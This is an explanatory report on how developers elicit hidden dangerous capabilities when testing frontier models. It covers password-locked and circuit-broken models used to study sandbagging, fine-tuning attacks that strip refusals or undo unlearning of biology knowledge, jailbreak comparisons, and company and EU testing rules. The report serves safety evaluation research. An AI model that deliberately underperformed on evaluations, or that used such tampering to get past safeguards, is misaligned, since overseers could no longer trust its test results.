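The virology task ranked the three models in the same order as the human trial, but the weapons questions did not. An evaluator who relied on the weapons questions would have concluded that Opus 4 was no more helpful than Sonnet 3.7 and missed the large rise in uplift. Anthropic considered those questions unreliable because people graded the answers by hand. Three models are too few to prove that the virology task is a good proxy, but a developer could collect automated and human trial results for more models over time and learn which automated tests predict what people achieve.

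A proxy can also miss a gap between two versions if both have too small a token budget. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 suspect that a biological design task had this problem, because the model had one million tokens, worth about $50, while the human experts had two to three hours. In AISI's cyber tests, newer models gained more than older ones from a larger budget. If the same is true in biology, two versions that look equal on a small budget might differ considerably on a large one.

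The same method can apply a trial's results to a version that an attacker has altered. No human trial has tested OpenAI's maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss, but that model was generally weaker in biology than a helpful-only o3. Participants in the laboratory trial could use o3 without its filters, as well as several other strong models. If they gained only modestly, a novice using the fine-tuned gpt-oss would probably not have gained much more.

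This inference is weaker than one between two snapshots of the same model. It depends on the laboratory trial, whose results were so uncertain that even a 2.6-fold benefit was possible. Fine-tuning can also change how a model helps people without changing its test scores. An attacker might train it to explain each step patiently, ask what has gone wrong and correct a beginner's misunderstandings. The biology tests in the comparison with o3 would not detect that, because each scores the model's answer to a well-posed question.

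## Checking that elicitation finds abilities known to be there

OpenAI's harmful fine-tuning barely raised gpt-oss's scores in cybersecurity. Either the model had little more ability to bring out, or this training was the wrong way to do it. A weak result from an altered model is reassuring only if the alteration would have revealed the ability in a model that had it.

How reassuring it is depends on how often the method misses. Let q be the evaluator's estimate, before testing, of the chance that the model has some dangerous ability, and let m be the share of such abilities that the method fails to find. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the model has the ability anyway is

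q × m / (q × m + 1 − q).

With q at 30%, a method that misses one ability in ten lowers the chance to about 4%, while one that misses half lowers it only to about 18%.

Researchers can't measure m on abilities they don't know about, so they give a model an ability, hide it, and measure how much of it each elicitation method recovers.

### Password-locked models

This kind of experiment dates from 2024, when Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues published *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The tasks included writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice exam questions.

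The score with the password shows what the model can do. An evaluator without the password sees only the weaker score and tries to raise it. The recovered share is the fraction of the gap between the two scores that the evaluator closes, as with a filtered model and its unfiltered twin.

On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer provides much less information to train on than a page of code.

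Having poor examples was a bigger problem than having few. When the researchers trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models overtook Llama 7B but often scored well below what they achieved with the password, however many examples they were given. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, in which Anthropic fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude. The problem will get worse once models can do things that no available expert or older model can demonstrate.

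An evaluator without good examples can use reinforcement learning, which only requires a way to recognise good answers. It recovered most of the hidden ability on the two coding tasks. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was so rarely right that there was little to reward. OpenAI reduced this problem with gpt-oss by training on easier security tasks. Evaluators could check the method directly by hiding a known security skill in a copy of the model and seeing whether the same training brings it back.

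### Models that are harder to unlock

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues built password-locked models, then made the hidden ability harder to recover with circuit breaking, which here changes the model's internal processing whenever the password is missing. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways to recover the ability in four of these models, all versions of Mistral. (Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability.) The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

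| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
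| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

The researchers developed the last method themselves. They sorted the model's attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another, into groups whose activity tends to vary together. The method adjusts only the heads that lose the most links to their own group when the model underperforms.

No method scored highest on all four models. Five worked examples did very well on the password-locked models, but on the circuit-broken base model they scored less than half as high as the best method. An evaluator who used only that method would have missed much of what the base model could do. No established method worked well on the circuit-broken, instruction-trained model, and the new one reached only 39%.

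Fine-tuning did poorly on the password-locked models, which seems to contradict the 2024 results. The number of training examples may explain much of the difference. Niyigaba and colleagues used multiple-choice tests and, in their main experiments, only four training examples, while the earlier study needed a few hundred.

A method can also help one model and hurt another. When the researchers told ordinary models to underperform, giving them five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's score on a general knowledge test by 46 points and lowered Mistral-24B's by 9.

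In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a blind version of the experiment. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability, and a second team had to work out which. Prompting was unreliable. Fine-tuning on one correct answer to the task being tested recovered the full hidden performance of both models that hid ability. But the second team found only one of them, because it ran out of time to apply fine-tuning to tasks that involve tools. The researchers later confirmed that the method would have worked on those tasks too.

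Training on a different task was less dependable. It raised the scores of the model that underperformed broadly but had almost no effect on the model that hid a single skill. Evaluators therefore need examples of the task they want to measure.

In the same experiment, the second team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, but this recovered none of the hidden ability. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had some success with such training, though often with material much closer to the test. A helpful-only version can show whether refusals caused a low score, but it can't rule out that something else is suppressing an ability.

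The same training also lowered the models' scores on most tasks, so an alteration can make a model more willing to help but less able to. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing how well safeguards withstand tampering, measures both the model's harmfulness and its general ability after each attack.

### Predicting one kind of attack from another

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight methods of unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge, to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Including snapshots from different stages, they had 65 versions of the model. They then tried to recover the knowledge, which the model had learned in its ordinary training, with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or internal activity.

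The original model answered 70% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. The best version from each of the eight unlearning methods scored 24% to 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The most successful prompt attack raised these scores only to 27% to 39%, so an evaluator who stopped there might have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone. Changing the weights or internal activity brought seven of the eight versions back to 57% to 71%. The eighth reached only 36%, but its unlearning method had left it barely able to write fluently.

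Fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best prompt attack in 64 of the 65 versions. AISI also supplied a private prompt attack, which most of the researchers could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack in 60 versions.

This makes fine-tuning useful for testing closed models as well. Nobody can try every jailbreak users might invent, but a developer can fine-tune its own model and treat the result as a cautious estimate of what a future jailbreak could extract. AISI's attack did better than fine-tuning in five versions, so the estimate is not a guaranteed maximum.

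Che and colleagues also tested whether the results of some attacks could predict how well the most successful prompt attack would do. With four prompt attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77. It rose to 0.83 when the four could include attacks that change the model's weights or internal activity. The share of the variation that the predictions explain, which is the square of the correlation, therefore rose moderately, from about 59% to 69%.

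The 65 versions all come from one model, and many are snapshots of the same training run, so they provide less evidence than 65 unrelated models would. The researchers repeated the work with nine models that other developers had fine-tuned, eight of them to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning attacks again tended to extract more than prompting attacks, but nine models were too few to establish whether the results of one kind of attack reliably predict the results of the other.

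### Revealing an ability or teaching it

A higher score after fine-tuning points to a hidden ability only if the fine-tuning didn't teach that ability. Taylor and colleagues found that fine-tuning clearly taught models to win at noughts and crosses. One example raised most models' scores to nearly 100%, including the scores of models that weren't hiding any ability. The computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the example.

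On one set of capture-the-flag tasks, the password raised a model's score by 13 points, while fine-tuning on one example raised it by about 35, or about 270% of the password's gain. The extra 22 or so points can't have come from undoing the lock. The example may have taught the model something, or brought out skill that it didn't show even with the password.

An evaluator can check whether training revealed an ability or taught it by giving the same training to a control model that never had the ability. Suppose the suspect model's score rises from 30 to 60 and the control's rises from 30 to 40. The training probably taught about 10 points' worth, and the other 20 points are evidence that the suspect model already had the ability. The two models need to be similar, because a weaker control might learn less from the same training.

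Elicitation can improve scores even in control models that hide nothing. In the blind experiment, one such model gained 10 points on graduate-level science questions, and the second team wrongly took this as a sign of hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing hidden underperformance may be easier than detecting it. This is good news for safety testing, since the evaluator mainly needs to know how capable the model can become.

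In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) devised a sharper test for factual knowledge. They chose facts that a model can't work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events, and had Llama 3 unlearn them all. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Learning when the World Health Organization was founded doesn't help the model date a different event, so any answers it recovers must still have been in its weights.

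Retraining brought accuracy on the untaught facts back to at least 88% of the original model's. This figure includes correct guesses, so it somewhat overstates the recovery. For example, if the original model scored 60% on four-option questions and the retrained model scored 53%, the retrained model would have 88% of the original's score but only 80% of its margin above chance. The conclusion still holds, because a model that had really lost the facts would score about 25%.

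The test depends on the facts being independent, so a model that had never learned any of them should gain nothing on the held-out questions. Deeb and Roger checked this using invented people with random birth years. Skills are harder to separate, since practice on one security puzzle helps with the next, so they removed skill-based questions from their version of WMDP. An evaluator of such skills would still need a control model.

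Training on irrelevant material is a simpler check. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) almost completely restored the performance a model had before unlearning by training it on unrelated data, which could hardly have taught it the missing answers. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, which had never learned the material, did not improve at biology when trained on Wikipedia text.

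For a hosted model, the difference between revealing an ability and teaching one directly affects the threat, because a clever prompt might bring out an ability the model already has. Someone with the weights of an open-weight model can also teach it a new ability, so the cost of that training matters more.

### Whether planted abilities are too easy to recover

Planted abilities may be easier to recover than those hidden for other reasons. A password lock can be a simple rule, while a real model might fail to show an ability for reasons that depend on context in complicated ways. The training that locked Greenblatt and colleagues' models also taught them to imitate very good answers whenever the password was present, which may have made the ability unusually easy to recover.

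They tested part of this objection with very small models on an artificial task, applying simple functions to numbers. Some models learned the task first and were locked afterwards, while others were locked from the start of training. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but still only a small number.

Deeb and Roger's experiment addresses another part, because most of the facts they recovered came from the model's ordinary training. Their results also suggest that planting can bias a test the other way, because after unlearning, facts the researchers had added by fine-tuning seemed harder to recover than facts from ordinary training.

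In all these experiments, however, researchers deliberately hid the ability, even when the ability itself was natural. Few cases are known in which ordinary prompting missed an ability that nobody had hidden. The tests also had clear right answers. Taylor and colleagues warn that for open-ended work such as research, it may be impossible to write the perfect example that made their fine-tuning so effective.

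The experiments are therefore better for identifying weak methods than for confirming strong ones. If a developer's method can't recover an ability that the developer planted, its failure to find a dangerous one is little evidence that the model lacks it. Success is less conclusive, partly because the samples are small. A method that recovers ten planted abilities out of ten could still have a long-run miss rate (m) of 26%, since a method with that rate would recover all ten about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, a test that finds nothing lowers an initial 30% estimate that the model has the dangerous ability only to about 10%, and by less if natural abilities are harder to find than planted ones.

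## What company frameworks, laws and reporting standards require

When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) already gave fine-tuning as the appropriate step for models whose weights the company plans to publish. The framework had taken its current form four months before the model's release. Most other rules only require developers to make a serious effort to bring out a model's abilities, and let them decide which versions to test.

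### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's tests are meant to approximate everything that the attacker in its threat model could get out of the model it plans to release. The company therefore commits to testing with the model's most capable settings, the best scaffolds available at the time, and a version that almost never refuses requests for safety reasons. It accepts that this may have to be a separate version, in practice a helpful-only one. The rest of the test setup depends on the access an attacker would have.

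In these commitments, OpenAI doesn't say what refusal rate counts as negligible, how many attempts or tokens a model should get, or how much fine-tuning is enough. The answers depend on the threat model, which OpenAI also writes.

The company treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolds and other methods keep improving. It promises to follow new techniques and reassess its tests "as needed", but sets no schedule.

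OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, and significant changes to how it offers an existing one, such as letting customers fine-tune it. It covers smaller updates and distilled models (small models trained to imitate larger ones) only if their abilities have risen unexpectedly. If OpenAI has judged a model to be below its High capability threshold, its distilled, fine-tuned or compressed versions of that model ordinarily need no further safety measures.

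The exemption saves work when the changes are minor, but somebody still has to run at least a quick test to notice an unexpected rise in capability. Also, if OpenAI wrongly placed the original model below High because it had used a weak scaffold, every version made from it would start with the same wrong classification.

If a model underperforms on purpose (sandbagging), OpenAI plans either to find a method that overcomes the behaviour or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's score. No method in the sandbagging experiments worked best on every model, so the upper bound may often be the safer choice.

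OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, judges the results. Its evidence includes the undisclosed score levels that METR discussed in its review of gpt-oss.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it had one. Axios reported on 18 August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says only that the company "will evolve" it.

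The changes in that announcement affect how OpenAI runs training and tests, but not which model versions it tests. OpenAI now isolates high-risk work more strictly and monitors every test with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

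Monitoring an activity takes about 20% as much computing as the activity itself, so it would raise the cost of a $10 cyber attempt to about $12. The extra $2 is worth paying to contain a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

On 1 September, still under its existing framework, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model. Version 2 of that framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the new safeguards and concludes that they are sufficient for release. Version 2 contains no Critical standard, so outsiders can't check that conclusion against a published text.

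Some of the Astra results in that post come from Daybreak Blue, an access tier for defensive security work with looser restrictions than the ordinary product. OpenAI doesn't say in the post how often that version refused. This omission matters little because Astra reached Critical, the highest threshold, anyway, but it would matter a great deal if OpenAI had used the same results to place Astra below that threshold.

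By 18 November OpenAI had added safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development or release (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Version 2 of the framework still appears to be the latest one published, so its wording on which model versions to test applies.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

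Before Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy went further than OpenAI's framework on stolen weights. It required Anthropic to assume that attackers might jailbreak or steal a model, and therefore to test without safety training that could hide abilities. Anthropic also had to consider what a realistic attacker could add through scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting. OpenAI mentions fine-tuning only for weights it plans to release, although a thief could also fine-tune a stolen closed model. Since the rewrite, Anthropic has continued to test helpful-only versions of its models, including one of Claude Mythos 5.

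In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind commits to seeking suitable scaffolds and other additions, so that its tests reflect the systems people are likely to build with a model. Shah and colleagues call for tests without safeguards in a research paper, and Meta says in a report on one model that it plans to add malicious fine-tuning to its cyber assessments. Such documents bind a company less than a published policy would.

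*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

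These scores are weak evidence of the quality of any company's tests, because the criteria cover much more than testing and the researchers looked for written commitments without checking whether companies kept them. They also found that most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, so a company that promises to fine-tune a model "as appropriate" can skip the fine-tuning without breaking its promise.

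Stelling and colleagues also warn that companies which measure risk relative to competitors could lower standards together. OpenAI's framework partly avoids this, because its High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021. But the framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise. If the competitor has almost no safeguards, only the last condition offers much protection, and OpenAI itself judges whether it is met.

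### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the models could cause large-scale harm. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025, but a company that doesn't sign must still satisfy the Act in another way.

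Appendix 3.2 of the Code covers elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods that reduce the risk of underestimating a model or being deceived by it. Their elicitation effort must match the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. Example methods include more computing during the test, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts.

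This standard rises over time, so a scaffold that was good enough in 2025 may no longer be. It also rises with the skill of the likely attackers, but the developer decides who those are. A developer that leaves skilled groups out of its threat model can therefore argue that it didn't need to fine-tune the model.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company might turn the Code into working rules, though METR warns that the example may not fully comply with the Code. The developer in the example gives independent evaluators its most capable model versions, including ones with minimal safeguards. The developer also runs quick tests during development, such as after each stage of training that follows the first large run.

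In guidelines that METR quotes, the European Commission counts everything a provider later develops from the same large training run as one model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 would therefore presumably count as one model, and so would GPT-6 Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6. A developer can't avoid responsibility for a less guarded version by selling it under another name.

The Code requires less work from a developer whose new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Broadly, the new model must create no new routes to serious harm and score no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmark tests. In METR's example, such a model does not need outside evaluators.

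Refusals can distort this comparison. Suppose the assessed model gets 60 of 100 questions right and the new one gets 58 but refuses ten. Without the refusals, the new model could get as many as 68. The developer should therefore compare versions of the two models that refuse at the same low rate. Even then, equal scores on quick tests don't rule out a difference on longer tasks, as with Anthropic's early snapshot of Opus 4.6.

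Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and request the technical access it needs. It can also require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For altered versions, the power to evaluate may matter more than the power to fine, because it could let the Commission check a developer's results independently.

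### When another firm modifies a model

When one company alters another's model, it generally becomes a provider with its own duties if its changes use more than a third of the computing that went into the original, under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025. This test is simple to apply, but the amount of computing is a poor measure of how much more dangerous the model has become.

For the larger gpt-oss model, the one-third threshold would be about 700,000 hours on H100 chips, or $1.4 million at two dollars an hour. Removing a model's refusals takes far less chip time. The attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models also took far less, under 0.1% of the chip time used to train each one. A firm could therefore publish a version with its refusals removed, or with some dangerous knowledge restored, and stay far below the threshold.

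In such cases, the original developer is still the main company with a duty to anticipate the altered version. If it has signed the Code and its model poses systemic risk, its testing has to match what likely misusers could do, which for open weights includes fine-tuning. METR imagined a well-funded start-up retraining gpt-oss. Such a start-up could cross the threshold and become a provider itself.

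Even then, the stricter duties might not apply. The AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 calculations. Training gpt-oss took 2.1 million H100 hours. At about 10^15 calculations a second, roughly the chip's top speed in a common number format, that comes to about 7.6 × 10^24 calculations. The model was therefore probably below the threshold, although the Commission can designate smaller models. EU law may not have required OpenAI's test of an altered gpt-oss, which was one of the most thorough published tests of its kind.

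### Rules in the United States

California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Such a law holds a company only to what its own framework promises, and it may discourage precise promises.

OpenAI uses a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), for this law and the EU Code. It covers disasters starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, while the Preparedness Framework is concerned with thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

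The newer document is less specific about testing, however. It keeps the statement that a single test gives a lower bound, but does not commit OpenAI to testing a version that rarely refuses or to fine-tuning a model before releasing its weights. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, but it designates the newer document as its framework under California law. Failing to test a low-refusal version might therefore break OpenAI's own policy without breaking the law.

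At the federal level, NIST's guidance on misuse risk is voluntary. Its second draft, from January 2025, advises developers on how to measure what malicious users could do with a model. In June 2026, the government ordered classified benchmarking of models' cyber abilities. Classified tests can use methods that would be dangerous to publish, but the public is unlikely to learn which versions the government tested.

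### What developers disclose

Even a strict testing rule is hard to enforce if the developer doesn't describe its tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. Under STREAM, a developer should name the exact version it tested, say which safeguards were active, and describe in detail how it elicited the model's capabilities.

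At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full, but none gave full details of elicitation, included an example question, or said concretely what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. On its best-documented test, the Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, while the Gemini report met no more than 5 of 19 on any test.

Small choices about test format and comparisons can change how a result looks. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model chose one correct answer. In SecureBio's recommended format, which requires the model to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier format had hidden. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its other models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three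 of six tests and possibly level with them on the rest.

All three reports came out before STREAM, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had reported about elicitation. The table groups the institute's findings by method.

| Company and model | Helpful-only version | Tools or scaffolds | More attempts or computing | Work on prompts |
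|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes, for weapons tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Yes, but tests not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes, but tests not specified |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
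| DeepSeek, R1 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A company may have used methods that it didn't report, so the last five rows show only what companies disclosed. Still, Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6 have open weights, so their users can do everything in the table and more. The Institute lists no fine-tuning on a dangerous task for any of the eight models, although the Code gives fine-tuning as an example of good elicitation.

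Readers also learn much less from the name of a method than from a description of it. If they know that OpenAI used a helpful-only version of GPT-5 for some tests, but not which ones, they can't tell whether refusals lowered a particular score.

### What outsiders can check

Some duties leave evidence that anyone can inspect, while others depend on choices that a developer makes in private.

| Requirement | What outsiders can check | What the developer decides |
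|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and test results | Whether the documents exist | How much to disclose |
| Test a version that rarely refuses | The refusal rate, if published | What rate is negligible |
| Use the best or state-of-the-art methods | Whether a published method looks outdated | Which methods suit the model |
| Fine-tune before releasing weights | Whether a report describes the training | How much training and which data |
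| Match the means of likely misusers | Whether the tests fit the published threat model | Who counts as a likely misuser |
| Retest after a significant change | Whether new results follow an announced change | Which changes are significant |

Outsiders can check far more about an open-weight model than about a closed one. If they alter the model using methods that were available when the developer tested it, and get a much higher score than the developer did, they have good evidence that the developer's test was too weak.

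Developers have reasons to keep some details private, because a full account of how they drew out a dangerous ability might help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers give the full account to an independent party, which would publicly confirm that the testing followed good practice. METR's review of the gpt-oss study came close to this, although OpenAI had to approve what METR published.

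A reviewer needs test transcripts and access to the altered model to check whether the developer's testing method worked. The reviewer could then look for hidden refusals and try another scaffold to see whether the score rises. A written description alone would only let the reviewer confirm that the developer had chosen a sensible method.

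## Choosing and justifying a list of versions

Most rules leave the choice of versions to the developer, so a developer that wants outsiders to trust its tests has to explain that choice. It can justify testing a version on four grounds, each of which has exceptions: a plausible actor could build it, it is at least as capable as the versions left out, the developer will deploy it, or later improvements will make it likely.

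### Four grounds and their exceptions

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm because a plausible attacker could do the same. That justification works for open-weight models, which anyone can alter without permission, but it is too narrow for closed ones. Nobody outside Anthropic can build a helpful-only Claude, yet someone who stole the weights or found a good jailbreak could get much of the same help. Evaluators should therefore consider what help a plausible attacker could get by any route, including theft.

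Which versions belong on the list depends on the actor. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The threshold for novel weapons concerns well-resourced teams, such as those with millions of dollars and help from recent PhDs. A fine-tuned version of a stolen model clearly belongs on the list for such a team, but a lone graduate would probably need someone else to steal and fine-tune the model first.

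Some actors can only send prompts to a hosted model, so an evaluator might leave out any version that gained a new ability from fine-tuning. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns that the training method does not show whether training created an ability or drew out one the model already had. Fine-tuning on very good examples can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more common. A developer that wants to leave out a version on these grounds needs evidence that its ability is new, such as the result of giving the same training to a control model.

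The second ground, greater capability, lets one test cover several versions. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only the larger of the two gpt-oss models because it was more capable. If the larger model stays below a threshold, the smaller one should too. But if the larger model had crossed the threshold, OpenAI would have learned little about the smaller one and would have had to test it separately.

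Testing a stronger version can replace testing a weaker one only if the stronger version is better at every relevant task. None of Anthropic's snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 was best on every test, so testing only one would not have covered the rest.

Deployment seems the most obvious reason to include a version. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised product that the company introduced on 5 November 2026, and customers will use that version regardless of what tests of the general model showed. But versions that customers never get can also matter. The public had no access to the research model that OpenAI held mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

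Employees can misuse internal versions too, so "deployment" should include use inside the company. For models that reach its threshold for automated research, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against malicious staff, taking into account that internal tools may have fewer restrictions than the products and that staff may make unauthorised changes to models. Anthropic presents this as advice for the whole industry and does not promise to follow it if other developers do not.

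The last ground covers versions that nobody can build yet, such as one that needs a scaffold still to be written. It matters less for a hosted model, because the developer can retest the model later and tighten the filters. It also has no natural limit, since an evaluator can always imagine a better tool. A version that depends on a technique not yet invented can't be tested, so the developer has to leave a margin below the threshold to allow for it.

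Combinations of models also count as versions to test. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) argues that they can create risks that testing each model separately would miss.

### How much elicitation is enough

After choosing a version, an evaluator has to decide how much effort to put into it. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a motivated attacker's effort as the standard, but see no clear boundary for when to stop.

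A cautious evaluator could try to outdo the attacker, counting the quality of the work as well as the hours. Shah and colleagues think this is probably too conservative and a poor way to spend effort on improving safety. They leave open how much effort would be right.

Their objection is convincing when a model is far from the threshold. If the model scores 20 and the threshold is 60, a month spent gaining two more points will not change any decision, and the engineers could spend that month strengthening the filters instead. If the model scores 57, two more points might matter a great deal.

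For an open-weight model, a developer that matches the effort of one group may still fall short of what an attacker can do. Many groups will work on the model after its release and publish what they learn, and an attacker can copy the best of their methods.

A developer can make the stopping point less arbitrary by choosing a rule in advance, such as stopping once three different methods in a row have each added less than two points. Wallace and colleagues had a similar reason to stop in cybersecurity, where none of their extra methods added more than four points. Such a rule works only if the methods really differ, because three variations on the same weak scaffold could all fail for the same reason.

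The developer can also stop when the score comes so close to the threshold that it will treat the threshold as reached anyway.

### Later improvements as extra training compute

To allow for later improvements, a developer needs some idea of how large they could be. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. They asked how much more computing a developer would have had to spend on the original training to get the same improvement. If a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a certain score with the new technique, and a model without the technique would need C′ to reach that score, then

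compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

In one of their examples, a second model picks the best of many solutions to a mathematics problem. Training this second model on human feedback about each step, instead of only on whether the final answer was right, raised the score by about 8 points. Using about 200 times more training compute had raised it by 20 points. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the new feedback had the same effect as 200^(8/20), or about 8, times more training compute.

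Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved a model more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improved it more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. They put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, and 1% of that is $500,000, which many groups that could never train such a model could afford to spend on improving one.

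The measure can make a technique look enormously valuable merely because extra training barely helps on the chosen test. For one combination of techniques in mathematics, the calculation gave a gain of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues concede that some of their estimates look implausibly high. They took their data from other researchers' papers, and those researchers may have chosen tests that favored their own methods. The gain can also change with model size, and larger models often benefit more.

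These estimates are for models from 2023 and earlier. Newer safety studies, including the cyber experiments on gpt-oss and on token budgets, more often report the points gained on a particular test. These figures are easier to use in a margin when the threshold is a score on the same test, but they may not hold for other tests.

### An example with eight versions

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and has set a threshold score of 60 on a proxy test. Someone could remove the model's refusals, give it tools or fine-tune it for the task. Each of these three changes can be present or absent, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. The developer tests five of them.

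| Tools | Fine-tuning | Score with refusals | Score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 12 | 40 |
| Yes | No | Not tested | 48 |
| No | Yes | Not tested | 42 |
| Yes | Yes | Not tested | 55 |

Tools alone add 8 points to the helpful-only version's score of 40, and fine-tuning alone adds 2. If the developer had tested these changes only separately, it would have predicted 40 + 8 + 2 = 50 for the version with both, but that version scores 55. The extra 5 points could arise because fine-tuning taught the model to use the tools well, which doesn't help a version without tools.

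The developer also adds 6 points for better scaffolds that may appear after the test. This raises the predicted score to 56, safely below the threshold, but the measured score to 61. Because fine-tuning seemed almost useless by itself, the developer might have skipped the combined version, and would then have reached the wrong conclusion.

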